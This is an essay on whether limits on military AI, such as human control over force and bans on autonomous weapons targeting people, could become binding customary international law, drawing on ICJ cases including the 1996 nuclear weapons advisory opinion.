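# Can limits on military AI become binding customary law without a treaty?

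## How custom becomes binding, and which rules on military AI are proposed

Customary international law (custom) is unwritten law. It forms when states in general follow a practice and accept that the law requires or permits it, and it then binds even states that never signed a treaty on the subject. Much of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, is custom that exists alongside the written conventions. No treaty deals specifically with the military use of artificial intelligence (AI), whether in weapons that select and strike targets on their own or in software that suggests targets to an officer. If states cannot agree on one, custom is the main remaining way to bind countries that do not want to sign.

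States have not yet agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Since 2016, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on arms that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few governments can block a decision. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that the parties' conference in November 2026 failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributed the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

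*International humanitarian law-making and new military technologies* (Shereshevsky, 2022) rates the prospect of new treaties in this field as very low, because states have very unequal access to the technology and so want different rules. Governments and other groups then turn to informal law-making, in which they argue over how to read old treaties and what custom already requires. Shereshevsky also sees two obstacles to informal law-making. States are unsure where their interests lie because nobody knows yet how armies will use the new systems, and accurate information about the systems is hard to get.

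### Treaties, pledges and custom

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it. In 1956, for example, the United States and Nicaragua signed a Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation. It allowed disputes about its meaning to go to the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, so Nicaragua could bring claims under it there in the 1980s. The treaty imposed no duties on other states, such as Honduras or France.

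A political pledge can look like a treaty on paper, but it has no legal force. Norway and Argentina led the drafting of the Safe Schools Declaration, in which states promise to protect schools and universities in wartime. A government that endorses the declaration and then breaks it will face criticism, but breaking the promise is not in itself illegal.

Customary law can bind a state that has not signed a treaty. For example, a state must let foreign merchant ships pass through its coastal waters to reach a port, provided they do no harm on the way, even if it never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the convention's article on this right only writes down existing custom. The Court took the same view of each state's sovereignty over the air above its territory.

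A rule can exist in both a treaty and custom. The 1986 ruling came in a case that Nicaragua brought over American support for armed rebels and the mining of its harbours. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation that excluded disputes arising under multilateral treaties, so the Court could not apply the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. It applied the customary ban instead, reasoning that treaty and customary rules exist separately even when they are identical. For example, a state that suspends a treaty because the other side has broken an essential part of it must still follow the customary rule.

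### Practice and acceptance as law

Under Article 38(1)(b) of its Statute, the International Court of Justice applies "international custom, as evidence of a general practice accepted as law". Lawyers split this phrase into two elements. State practice includes states' actions, official statements and legislation and, in some conditions, their failure to act. *Opinio juris* is their acceptance that the law requires or permits the practice, not merely that it is convenient, polite or wise.

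The classic account of how the elements fit together is *North Sea Continental Shelf*, in which the International Court of Justice (1969) had to identify the rules for dividing the seabed between West Germany and its neighbours, Denmark and the Netherlands. The neighbours wanted a line drawn by equidistance, with each point equally far from the nearest coasts. A 1958 convention provided for that method, but West Germany was not a party to it. The neighbours therefore argued that equidistance had become custom, and they cited some fifteen boundaries that states had drawn this way.

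The Court was not persuaded. Over half of the states that drew those boundaries were parties to the convention or soon became parties, so they were presumably just applying it. The others might have chosen equidistance because it is practical, and the Court found "not a shred of evidence" that they felt obliged to. Even many more such cases would not have been enough, because the acts must amount to a settled practice and be carried out in a way that shows states believe the law requires them. The Court observed that states follow diplomatic protocol almost without exception, but do so from courtesy or tradition, with no sense of legal duty.

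The judges adopted a related point from the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Court's predecessor. States had often refrained from bringing a certain kind of criminal prosecution, but their restraint could create custom only if they were conscious of a duty to refrain. The same reasoning applies to any supposed ban on a weapon. A state that has never fielded an autonomous weapon may believe the law forbids it, or it may lack the money, the engineers or the need.

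In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice added three refinements. First, Nicaragua and the United States agreed on what custom forbade, but the Court held that their agreement did not settle the matter, because practice must confirm what states declare. Second, conduct need only be generally consistent with the rule, provided that other states treat departures from it as breaches. Third, a state that appears to break a rule, but defends itself by an exception within the rule, confirms the rule. The United States had pleaded such an exception, collective self-defence. American officials had also given political reasons for intervening, such as Nicaragua's ideology and its level of armament, but the Court read these as statements of policy and not as claims about the law.

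Suppose a government is accused of letting a machine choose which people to kill. If it replies that an officer approved every strike, its answer supports a rule requiring human control. Replying that the law contains no such requirement would count against the rule, even though the facts may be the same.

The two judgments are somewhat in tension. In 1969 the Court gave almost no weight to fifteen actual boundaries, yet in 1986 it was willing to infer that states accepted the ban on force from their attitude towards General Assembly resolutions, though "with all due caution". The kind of rule explains part of the difference. Obeying a prohibition leaves little evidence, so the question becomes why states hold back. Most of the proposed limits on military AI are prohibitions or close to it, so their supporters will have to rely on official statements more than the parties to a boundary dispute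 would.

### A working test

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law, has turned such rulings into practical guidance. The United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) sets out the Commission's sixteen conclusions and explains them. Governments had commented before the second reading, according to the Commission's summary of the project. In December 2018, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, *Identification of customary international law* (2019), that took note of the conclusions and commended them to everyone who has to identify custom. The Assembly's legal committee had approved the draft resolution without a vote, according to a United Nations report. The conclusions are not binding, but they are the closest thing to an agreed test for identifying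 custom.

The Commission requires both practice and acceptance as law, and a separate inquiry into each. A practice that states do not accept as law is only usage, and a belief without practice is, in the Commission's words, "mere aspiration". Some scholars have proposed dropping one element, or letting strong evidence of one make up for weak evidence of the other, but the Commission notes that neither states nor courts have adopted these theories. The Commission also applies the same test in every field, so a rule on weapons must meet the same test as a rule on embassies, although the kinds of evidence will differ.

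Only states can create custom, apart from a limited role for international organisations, such as the European Union, to which members have transferred powers. Many kinds of state conduct count, and none automatically carries more weight than the others. The material that military AI is likely to produce falls into the Commission's categories as follows.

| Material | Does it count as practice? | Does it show acceptance as law? |
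|---|---|---|
| Use of a weapon in battle | Yes, once other states know of it | Not by itself |
| A national law or directive on weapons | Yes | Only if it reflects a view of what international law requires |
| A military manual | Yes | Yes, where it sets out legal duties |
| A vote or statement on a UN resolution | Yes | Possibly; votes against and abstentions point the other way |
| Not building or using a weapon | Yes, if the restraint is deliberate | Only if a sense of legal duty explains the restraint |
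| A statement by the Red Cross, a campaign group or a company | No | No, though a state's reply to it can |

The requirement that other states know of the conduct is especially hard to meet for military AI, because armies do not publish how their targeting software works or how long an operator looks at the screen. The Commission finds it difficult to see how confidential conduct could help to form custom until other states learn of it, so an army that uses these systems carefully may contribute as little as one that uses them carelessly.

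Practice must also be general, which the Commission defines as widespread, representative and consistent. No fixed number of states is required, and the number needed depends on how often the occasion arises, since nearly all states exchange diplomats but few launch satellites. The participating states should represent different regions and interests, and must include the "specially affected" states, those most involved in the activity. In 1969 the Court described the required practice as "extensive and virtually uniform". Scattered lapses do little harm, but a real split can prevent a rule from forming. In Norway's fisheries dispute with Britain, the Court concluded that there was no general rule for measuring the mouths of bays, because some states used a ten-mile limit and others used different limits.

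The test does not require a long history. The 1969 judgment held that a short period is no bar in itself, and the Commission confirmed that no particular duration is necessary, though some time must pass because there is no "instant custom". The newness of military AI therefore does not in itself rule out a customary rule. The harder problem is that a few years may not produce enough occasions on which states visibly obey a rule, or break one and have to explain themselves.

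The clearest evidence that a state accepts a practice as law is a public statement on its behalf that custom requires, forbids or permits the practice. Published legal opinions, diplomatic letters, court decisions and treaty provisions can also help, as can a failure to protest under some conditions. The weight of all this evidence depends on context. A minister's considered statement counts for more than a remark made in the heat of the moment, and practice that burdens a state or goes against its clear interests is more likely to reflect a sense of obligation. The Commission does not count merely obeying a treaty or domestic law as evidence of acceptance. If an army requires an officer's approval for every strike because its own regulations demand it, outsiders can learn little about custom from this until the government explains why it wrote the regulations.

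### How a treaty can turn into custom

Treaties and custom influence each other, and the General Assembly's text distinguishes three ways a treaty rule can come to match a customary one.

A treaty may codify custom that already exists. For example, treaties have codified the right of passage through coastal waters, and the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation codified sovereignty over airspace.

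A treaty may also crystallise a rule that was still forming when the negotiators met. In 1945 President Truman proclaimed that the United States had rights over the continental shelf off its coast. Other states followed with similar proclamations, and the opening articles of the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf adopted the main idea. The International Court of Justice treated those articles as reflecting accepted or at least emerging custom.

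Finally, a treaty may generate a new custom when states outside the treaty begin to follow its rule as law. The Commission warns against finding this lightly. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that equidistance had become custom in this way, and lost. The Court's reasons are useful to anyone drafting a weapons treaty in the hope that its rules will spread beyond its parties. A rule must be capable of serving as a general rule of law. The Court doubted that the equidistance article met this test, because it required states to try for agreement first, made an exception for "special circumstances" whose meaning remained in dispute, and let parties opt out by reservation. UN drafts on autonomous weapons call for human judgement and control that is "context-appropriate". That qualifier may be sensible, but it raises the same doubt as "special circumstances", since two states could both claim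 to respect the standard while doing quite different things.

When the parties to a treaty follow it among themselves, the treaty explains their conduct, so the behaviour of states outside it is more valuable as evidence of custom. As more states join, fewer outsiders remain to provide that evidence. Near-universal membership can itself suggest that a rule is customary, but even then the Commission asks for practice that does not rest on the treaty alone.

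No adopted text on military AI could do any of this. For now, custom can form only directly, as practice and acceptance build up without a treaty, much as they did between Truman's proclamation and the 1958 conference. The drafts still have some use, because what governments say while negotiating a text can reveal what they think the law already is, even if they never adopt the text.

### Old law for new machines

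People often conflate the question of whether existing custom already governs AI in war with the question of whether a new rule, written for AI, could become custom. The answer to the first can be a clear yes even while the second remains open.

Most of the existing law consists of three customary rules on attacks. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to target only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to check their targets and spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Because none of these rules refers to a particular technology, nobody has to prove that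 states have a settled practice of applying distinction to neural networks, just as nobody had to prove it for drones.

How the rules apply to a machine depends on what it does. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its October 2025 position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Its sensors register heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and it strikes when the readings match a stored target profile. Such a weapon need not contain any AI. Landmines fit the definition, as do the rapid-fire guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The definition excludes decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets or actions for a human who then decides. It also excludes weapons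 that merely steer themselves or lock on to a target that someone has already chosen.

The legal difference between an autonomous weapon and software that recommends targets is clear, but the practical difference may be small. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets, spending a few seconds on each, is still legally the one who decides. A ban on certain autonomous weapons would not cover that officer's software, but the general duties of distinction and precautions would still apply to its use.

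The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what will set off a strike, or when or where it will happen. Yet the ICRC holds that a human must judge the lawfulness of each attack, so the judgement has to come before activation and cover every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. That is feasible if the targets are warships and the weapon runs for an hour in an empty stretch of sea. It is harder with a house, which becomes a lawful target only through its use and may stop being one before the weapon arrives. It is harder still with people, because a fighter who surrenders or falls wounded gains protection at once. The ICRC concludes that existing law permits autonomous weapons only under strict limits on their targets, location and duration of operation.

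If the ICRC has correctly derived its limits from existing law, they already bind every state and need no new practice. The Commission allows some deduction of specific rules from general ones, as an aid and with caution. But deduction works only as far as states accept the steps, and the ICRC concedes that states disagree about which limits follow from the existing rules. If important military powers do not accept that a limit follows from existing law, it has to qualify as a new rule, with its own practice and *opinio juris*. Those powers' agreement that "IHL applies" cannot substitute for either.

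### The five candidate rules

Proposals on military AI differ a good deal in wording, but five rules cover most of what governments and humanitarian organisations have asked for:

1. Existing IHL applies to military AI.
2. Humans must keep judgement and control over the use of force.
3. No autonomous weapons may target people.
4. New weapons must have a legal review before armed forces field them.
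5. Only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons.

The rule that IHL applies to military AI restates old law. The CCW parties affirmed it for autonomous weapons in 2019, in eleven guiding principles, and the General Assembly has since affirmed it in several resolutions. Antonio Coco, in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), describes a prevailing consensus among states that existing law governs these systems throughout their life cycle. The ICRC reads the rule as already outlawing a weapon so opaque that its user cannot predict what it will hit, because custom prohibits weapons that no one can direct at a specific military target. But the rule mostly establishes which body of law applies, without specifying what that law requires of a programmer or a commander.

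It is disputed whether the duty to keep human judgement and control is already part of the law or would be new. The ICRC regards it as implicit in existing law. The treaty rules on precautions address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who can only be people, and in 2019 the GGE called human judgement "essential" for lawful use of these weapons. The legal scholar Eric Talbot Jensen takes the opposite view in a 2020 article, *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error) in the Law of Armed Conflict*. Both sides can accept that people answer for the attacks they launch. They disagree over whether the law governs how a result comes about, or only whether the attack hit a lawful target with tolerable harm to civilians. A rule that only requires a human to be responsible for the decision to attack restates existing law, but one that demands a set amount of supervision, or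 the ability to stop a weapon in flight, adds to it.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be new law. The ICRC considers such use difficult if not impossible to reconcile with the principle of distinction, but it still asks states to enact the ban in a treaty. Its model is the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines, which outlawed mines set off by a person but not anti-vehicle mines. A separate argument relies on the Martens clause, a treaty provision that invokes humanity and public conscience where no specific rule exists. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians, and an operator can nearly always step in. This practice may not meet the North Sea case's requirement that states act from a sense of legal duty, because the pattern may simply reflect engineering: a sensor can recognise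 a missile far more easily than an enemy soldier. Mines have always been an exception to the pattern, and the ICRC sees armies widening the range of targets and situations in which they use autonomous weapons.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires its parties to review new weapons by determining whether a weapon they develop or acquire would break international law. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but the duty would bind them too if it were customary law. By the Commission's reasoning, a review by a party to the protocol is weak evidence of custom, because the treaty explains it. Reviews by states outside the protocol are stronger evidence, because a state that follows a treaty rule that does not bind it may be showing that it accepts the rule as law, unless it offers another explanation. The ICRC holds that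 a weapon that changes its behaviour through machine learning needs a new review whenever the change affects how it selects or strikes targets. A state could accept a general duty to review weapons without accepting this requirement.

A rule that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons would also be an addition to existing law, since no treaty contains it. It is the narrowest of the proposed rules and probably the easiest to state, because it concerns a single decision and does not require defining how much supervision is enough. It is also the rule for which the fewest states could supply practice, because the Commission looks above all to states that have had an opportunity to apply a rule, and only nine possess nuclear weapons. None has used one in war since 1945, and governments disclose little about their launch procedures. Most of the evidence would have to come from the nine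 states' public statements, and from whether they describe human control of a launch as a legal duty or simply as good sense.

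## Nuclear weapons: why the International Court of Justice found no customary ban

In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice found by eleven votes to three that there was no customary ban on nuclear weapons, even though no state had used one in war since August 1945 and the UN General Assembly had repeatedly declared their use illegal. Supporters of limits on military AI may want to rely on the same kinds of evidence, state restraint and UN votes, so the court's reasons bear directly on their case.

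Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) describes how the question reached the Court through the World Court Project, a campaign led by groups of lawyers, doctors and peace activists. In December 1994 the General Assembly asked the Court whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". Twenty-eight states filed written statements, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France. The Court replied with an advisory opinion, which gives legal advice to the UN body that requested it and, unlike a judgment, does not bind states.

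Several governments objected to the word "permitted". Relying on the *Lotus* judgment, they argued that a state may do whatever international law does not forbid, so their opponents had to prove a prohibition. The Court saw no need to rule on the burden of proof, because the nuclear powers accepted, or at least did not dispute, that humanitarian law restricted them. It still looked for a prohibition, observing that states outlaw weapons by prohibiting them, not by withholding permission. On the same approach, a government would need no authorisation to field an autonomous weapon, and anyone claiming that custom forbids it would have to show the rule.

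### The search for a treaty ban

The Court first considered whether any treaty banned nuclear weapons. Some states argued that nuclear weapons poison their victims and so fall under the treaties of 1899, 1907 and 1925 that ban poison and gas. The Court replied that the parties to those treaties had always understood them to cover weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate, and had never treated them as covering nuclear weapons. States had outlawed biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 through treaties written for the purpose, but no such treaty existed for nuclear weapons when the Court gave its opinion in 1996.

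States made many narrower agreements. In the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, Latin American states renounced nuclear weapons. In a protocol, the five recognised nuclear powers promised not to use them against the treaty's parties, but most of the five attached conditions. France, for instance, preserved its full right of self-defence, and the Soviet Union reserved the right to review its promise if a party joined a nuclear power in an attack. None of the treaty's parties objected to these conditions. In 1995 the five gave similar assurances to the non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. All except China made an exception for attacks carried out in alliance with a nuclear power.

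Some states saw a general ban emerging from the accumulated treaty limits on nuclear weapons. Others replied that states would not have negotiated these limits if the law already banned the weapons. The Court held that the treaties could be seen as "foreshadowing a future general prohibition" but did not amount to one, and it noted that no one had objected to the nuclear powers' reservations.

Any partial agreement on military AI would face the same argument. Suppose states agreed to keep autonomous weapons out of cities, and a military power signed with an exception for self-defence. If the others said nothing, a court could later treat their silence as acceptance that such weapons are lawful in self-defence and everywhere outside cities. States that regard those uses as already illegal would have to say so when they sign, and object to the exception.

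### Half a century of non-use

Opponents of nuclear weapons argued that non-use since 1945 was a consistent practice and showed that the nuclear powers believed use would be illegal. The nuclear powers and some of their allies said they had always reserved the right to use the weapons against an armed attack that threatened their vital security interests, and that the weapons had not been used because the circumstances that might justify use had fortunately not arisen.

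The Court declined to rule on deterrence, the policy of discouraging attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, but it noted as a fact that a number of states had followed the policy through most of the Cold War and still did. Because states were "profoundly divided" over whether non-use expressed a legal conviction, the Court could not find *opinio juris*. As in *Lotus*, abstaining from an act counts toward custom only if the state abstains out of a sense of duty. Another thirty years without nuclear war have passed since the opinion, but they do not solve the problem, because it concerned states' reasons for abstaining rather than the length of the period.

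The practice on the other side was also substantial. A state engages in practice when it designs a weapon, deploys it and announces when it would fire it, even if it never does. The Court's vice-president, the American judge Stephen Schwebel, stressed this practice in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel* (1996), describing forces kept ready to launch around the clock for decades, at vast expense and with the support of allies who relied on their protection.

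The evidence of restraint is weaker for military AI than for nuclear weapons, because the nuclear powers had usable weapons and many crises in which they could have used them. If a government openly develops an autonomous weapon and reserves the right to use it, its practice already counts against a customary ban. Restraint would start to count as evidence for a ban if governments that could field these weapons said publicly that the law forbids them to do so.

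### What General Assembly votes can prove

Opponents of nuclear weapons also relied on a series of General Assembly resolutions. In the first, Resolution 1653 of 1961, the Assembly declared that using nuclear weapons would violate the UN Charter and be a crime against humanity. The nuclear powers answered that such resolutions are not binding and that many states had refused to support them.

Under the Court's test, which lawyers still use, a resolution does not make law but can be evidence that a rule exists or that *opinio juris* is emerging. This depends on the resolution's content, the conditions of its adoption, and whether states accept it as stating a rule. A series of resolutions may also show acceptance growing gradually.

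The nuclear resolutions failed the test because several had passed with "substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions". They showed deep concern but did not establish a shared belief that using nuclear weapons was illegal. According to Schwebel, Resolution 1653 passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions, and four of the five nuclear powers voted against it. Later majorities were larger, which he attributed partly to the growth of UN membership. He also thought that repeating a resolution despite continuing and significant opposition shows that the rule it states is not law.

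The Court also reasoned that if a specific ban had existed, the Assembly could have cited it in Resolution 1653 instead of arguing from general rules of war that nuclear weapons were illegal. Some states went further and argued that, by asking for a treaty, the Assembly had conceded that using nuclear weapons was still lawful. Shahabuddeen (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, convincingly replied that in 1946 the Assembly had affirmed that genocide was already a crime under international law and, in the same resolution, had called for a draft convention on it. A government can therefore ask for a treaty on autonomous weapons and still maintain that existing law forbids some of them. But it is then interpreting existing law, so its vote does little to prove a new and separate rule.

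In 2019 the Court applied the same test and reached the opposite result. The General Assembly had asked about the Chagos Archipelago, which Britain detached from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. The answer depended largely on whether the right of peoples to self-determination was already customary law at that time. The judges relied on Resolution 1514, the Assembly's 1960 declaration on ending colonial rule, which passed by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions. They held that it declared a customary right, given its content and the conditions of its adoption.

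No state cast a negative vote in 1960, and none of those that voted contested the right itself. Some that abstained said they were concerned about the time needed to put it into effect. Colonies were also becoming independent in large numbers, so practice and the vote supported each other. In the nuclear case, the opposing states rejected the rule, and their military policy contradicted it.

For military AI, the vote count on a resolution is a first indication of whether states accept a customary rule, but their explanations for their votes matter more. An abstention over timing or procedure is compatible with such a rule, but a government's statement that no rule exists seriously weakens the case for one, especially if that government is building the weapons. The resolution would also need to declare what the law is, because even a unanimous vote to express concern or urge negotiations would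 prove little about custom.

### Old rules and a new weapon

After the Court found no specific ban, it turned to the general law of armed conflict. It named two cardinal principles that bind all states as custom. The first, distinction, prohibits weapons that cannot be used in a way that distinguishes civilians from combatants. The second prohibits causing combatants unnecessary suffering.

The Court held that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future", and cited the Martens clause in support. A small minority had doubted that the rules of humanitarian law covered nuclear weapons, because most of them were older than nuclear weapons and the diplomatic conferences of 1949 and 1974–77 had not dealt with such weapons. No state had argued before the Court that a weapon fell outside the law because it was new. Russia, Britain and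 the United States had each said that the law of armed conflict governs nuclear weapons.

This part of the opinion transfers most easily to AI. It supports the first candidate rule, that existing IHL applies to military AI. If the law covered a weapon that could destroy whole cities, it is hard to see why it would not cover a drone that picks its own targets.

States agreed that international humanitarian law (IHL) applied to nuclear weapons but disagreed about what it required. Britain argued that a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas, or at troops in a sparsely populated area, might cause comparatively few civilian casualties. Other states replied that the blast, heat and radiation of any nuclear weapon would inevitably strike both civilians and soldiers. The Court accepted neither view. No state defending limited use had specified exactly when it would be justified, or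 shown that it would not escalate into all-out nuclear war. The Court said that using nuclear weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with IHL, but it lacked the facts to conclude that every use would breach it. The states that now affirm that IHL applies to military AI could disagree just as widely about what it requires of a particular system.

### A divided answer

The judges voted separately on each part of their reply.

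| What the Court decided | Votes | Against |
|---|---|---|
| To answer the Assembly's request | 13 to 1 | Oda |
| No treaty or custom specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous | None |
| No treaty or custom comprehensively and universally prohibits it as such | 11 to 3 | Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry, Koroma |
| A threat or use that breaks the UN Charter's rules on force is unlawful | Unanimous | None |
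| Any threat or use should be compatible with IHL and with treaty obligations on nuclear weapons | Unanimous | None |
| The threat or use would generally break IHL, but the Court cannot say whether it would do so in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake | 7 to 7, with the president's casting vote | Schwebel, Oda, Guillaume, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry, Koroma, Higgins |
| States must pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament | Unanimous | None |

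The tied vote can mislead, because three of the seven judges who voted against that part, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, wanted a clearer finding of illegality. Shahabuddeen accepted the first half, with a reservation about the word "generally", but the judges could not vote on the two halves separately. Counting these three and the seven in favour, at least ten of the fourteen judges thought that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in most cases. Schwebel himself called that conclusion imprecise but not unreasonable. *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court*, a journal article on the case, also distinguishes the judges' common ground from the narrow majority, and notes that all fourteen wrote individually to explain their views.

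The second half of the answer on which the judges split evenly is the weakest part of the opinion. The Court based it on a state's right to survival, the long practice of deterrence and the nuclear powers' reservations. But it had held earlier in the opinion that force used in lawful self-defence must also comply with humanitarian law. On that reasoning, danger to a state can justify its use of force without relaxing the rules on how it fights. The passage would probably give little support to a government defending itself with autonomous weapons, because the Court linked its doubt to nuclear weapons and the special practice around them.

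### The dissents

Schwebel argued that fifty years of practice ruled out a total ban. In his view, other states' acquiescence was enough "to abort the birth or survival" of any legal conviction against nuclear weapons, though he did not claim that it had made them lawful. He drew support from the NPT, in which almost every state had accepted that five countries would possess nuclear weapons until disarmament. He reasoned that possession means little without deterrence and that deterrence involves a threat of use, so the parties could not have regarded all use as illegal.

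Schwebel also argued that a nuclear depth charge might lawfully destroy a submarine about to launch nuclear missiles, since it would prevent far more harm than it caused. He thought a nuclear strike on an army in a desert might be lawful in some circumstances but not in others. His longest example was the Gulf War. In January 1991 James Baker, the American secretary of state, warned Iraq's foreign minister of severe retaliation if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, and Iraqi officials later said they had taken this to mean nuclear weapons. Schwebel considered the threat lawful and apparently successful. This example supports his argument less well than the submarine does, because a threat's success doesn't make it lawful, and the success itself is uncertain. Baker wrote that the president had already decided against a nuclear response, and the UN's chief weapons inspector urged caution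 about the Iraqi account.

Shahabuddeen, the judge from Guyana, drew a different conclusion from the same division among states. He reasoned that the nuclear powers' opposition would have prevented a new ban from forming after 1945, but that if a ban already existed by then, the other states' opposition would have prevented the nuclear powers from undoing it. Later practice therefore could not have changed the law, so the question was what the law had been at the start of the nuclear age. Shahabuddeen thought this could be answered. He argued, for example, that states could not have a right to do something that might end humanity and civilisation, because the UN Charter assumes that both will continue, and that fallout drifting into a neutral country would violate its neutrality.

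Weeramantry, of Sri Lanka, went further. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry*, he argued that the use of nuclear weapons was illegal in all circumstances and that the old treaties on poison and gas covered them as well. Koroma, of Sierra Leone, argued that the evidence before the Court already showed that any use would break humanitarian law, so the judges had no good reason not to say so.

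Schwebel and the majority had the better argument on whether a new customary ban had formed. Shahabuddeen practically conceded this when he wrote that the attitude of the nuclear powers made it difficult to prove that *opinio juris* had developed after 1945. The claim that existing law already forbade every use is harder to judge. It fails if even one realistic use would be lawful, and the submarine example is a serious candidate. Shahabuddeen replied that every use is unlawful because any nuclear strike carries some risk of escalating into a war that destroys humanity. That risk may be a good reason never to use the weapons, but the argument depends on a prediction about how governments would react, which the Court did not feel able to make. Shahabuddeen's criticism of the Court for leaving the question unanswered is stronger. With neither a ban nor an authorisation, use is lawful if states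 may do whatever is not forbidden and unlawful if they need authorisation, so the law gives a result either way. Schwebel disagreed with him about the result, but also called it "astounding" that the Court had none to offer.

Shahabuddeen's argument about the stalemate fits the second candidate rule, human judgement and control over the use of force, well. States that dislike this duty cannot abolish it by objecting now if existing law already contains it, as the ICRC argues, but their objections can keep it from forming if the ICRC is wrong. The outcome therefore depends on how one reads the old rules on distinction and precautions, and recent votes settle much less than either side might hope.

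His other arguments apply less readily to autonomous weapons. They rested on radiation, harm to future generations and the possible end of the human species, and he distinguished nuclear weapons from flame-throwers and napalm, which can cause shocking injuries but cannot annihilate humanity. Autonomous weapons also have uses that are much easier to defend than a nuclear strike at sea, such as shooting down missiles with a ship's gun. That example alone would defeat a claim that custom bans all autonomous weapons. The third candidate rule avoids this problem because it covers only weapons that target people.

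### The ban treaty and the powers outside it

Disarmament groups read the opinion as broadly as they could. Reaching Critical Will's factsheet *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion* presents it as a ruling that nuclear weapons are "generally illegal". This overstates the opinion, because the judges addressed threat and use and did not hold possession unlawful. Even the unanimous statement on disarmament has had limited effect. Schwebel doubted at the time whether it could bind anyone beyond the parties to the NPT. According to a critical commentary in InDepthNews (2026), the American delegation remarked in closing at the NPT's 2026 review conference that the agreement is called a non-proliferation treaty, not a disarmament treaty.

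In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the general prohibition that the Court had seen foreshadowed. The treaty forbids its parties to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and it entered into force in January 2021. States that still have nuclear weapons can join, but none has. Article 4, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires the parties to designate an authority to negotiate and verify the irreversible elimination of such states' nuclear weapons programmes.

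The nuclear powers also tried to stop the treaty from having any effect on custom. On the day of its adoption, the United States, Britain and France declared jointly that they would never join and would not accept any claim that the treaty reflects customary law or contributes to its development. China and Russia joined them in a similar statement in 2018. Such statements are evidence that the rule is not generally accepted, and a state that made them could also cite them to claim an exemption as an objector if a rule forms anyway.

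The treaty's first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, adopted a political declaration and nine decisions, all by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The parties agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but postponed a trust fund to pay for it. Melissa Parke, of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, put the number of signatories and parties at 101 and, in *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026), described attendance as the highest at any meeting of the parties.

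In the declaration, the parties challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Deterrence was the practice that prevented a customary ban in 1996. But only the states that rely on it can end it, and the parties expressed alarm that this reliance was increasing. Inter Press Service (2026) reported that nuclear-armed states and other parties seldom acknowledged the ban treaty at the NPT conference earlier in the year.

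The ban treaty has so far added little to custom under the test from the North Sea case. Its parties are only following the treaty, while the nuclear-armed states outside it have kept their arsenals and rejected the rule in writing. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have similarly little effect on custom if the main military powers refused to join. It would bind its members and might make these weapons less respectable, but adding more members without such weapons would not be enough to create custom.

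### Asking the Court about autonomous weapons

The General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion on autonomous weapons, as it did on nuclear weapons. Its 2023 and 2024 resolutions on autonomous weapons instead asked for a report by the Secretary-General and for consultations among states. The Assembly decides by vote, so a single government could not block a request for an opinion, as it can block proposals in the Geneva talks.

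Opponents would probably repeat the objections of 1996, when the United States and others called the question vague and abstract and warned that an answer could harm negotiations under way elsewhere. The Court rejected them all. It said that it may answer abstract questions, that it could not tell whether an opinion would help or hinder the talks, and that it would disregard how states had voted on the request. It also said that it had never used its discretion to refuse an opinion. Judges who followed this precedent would very likely answer.

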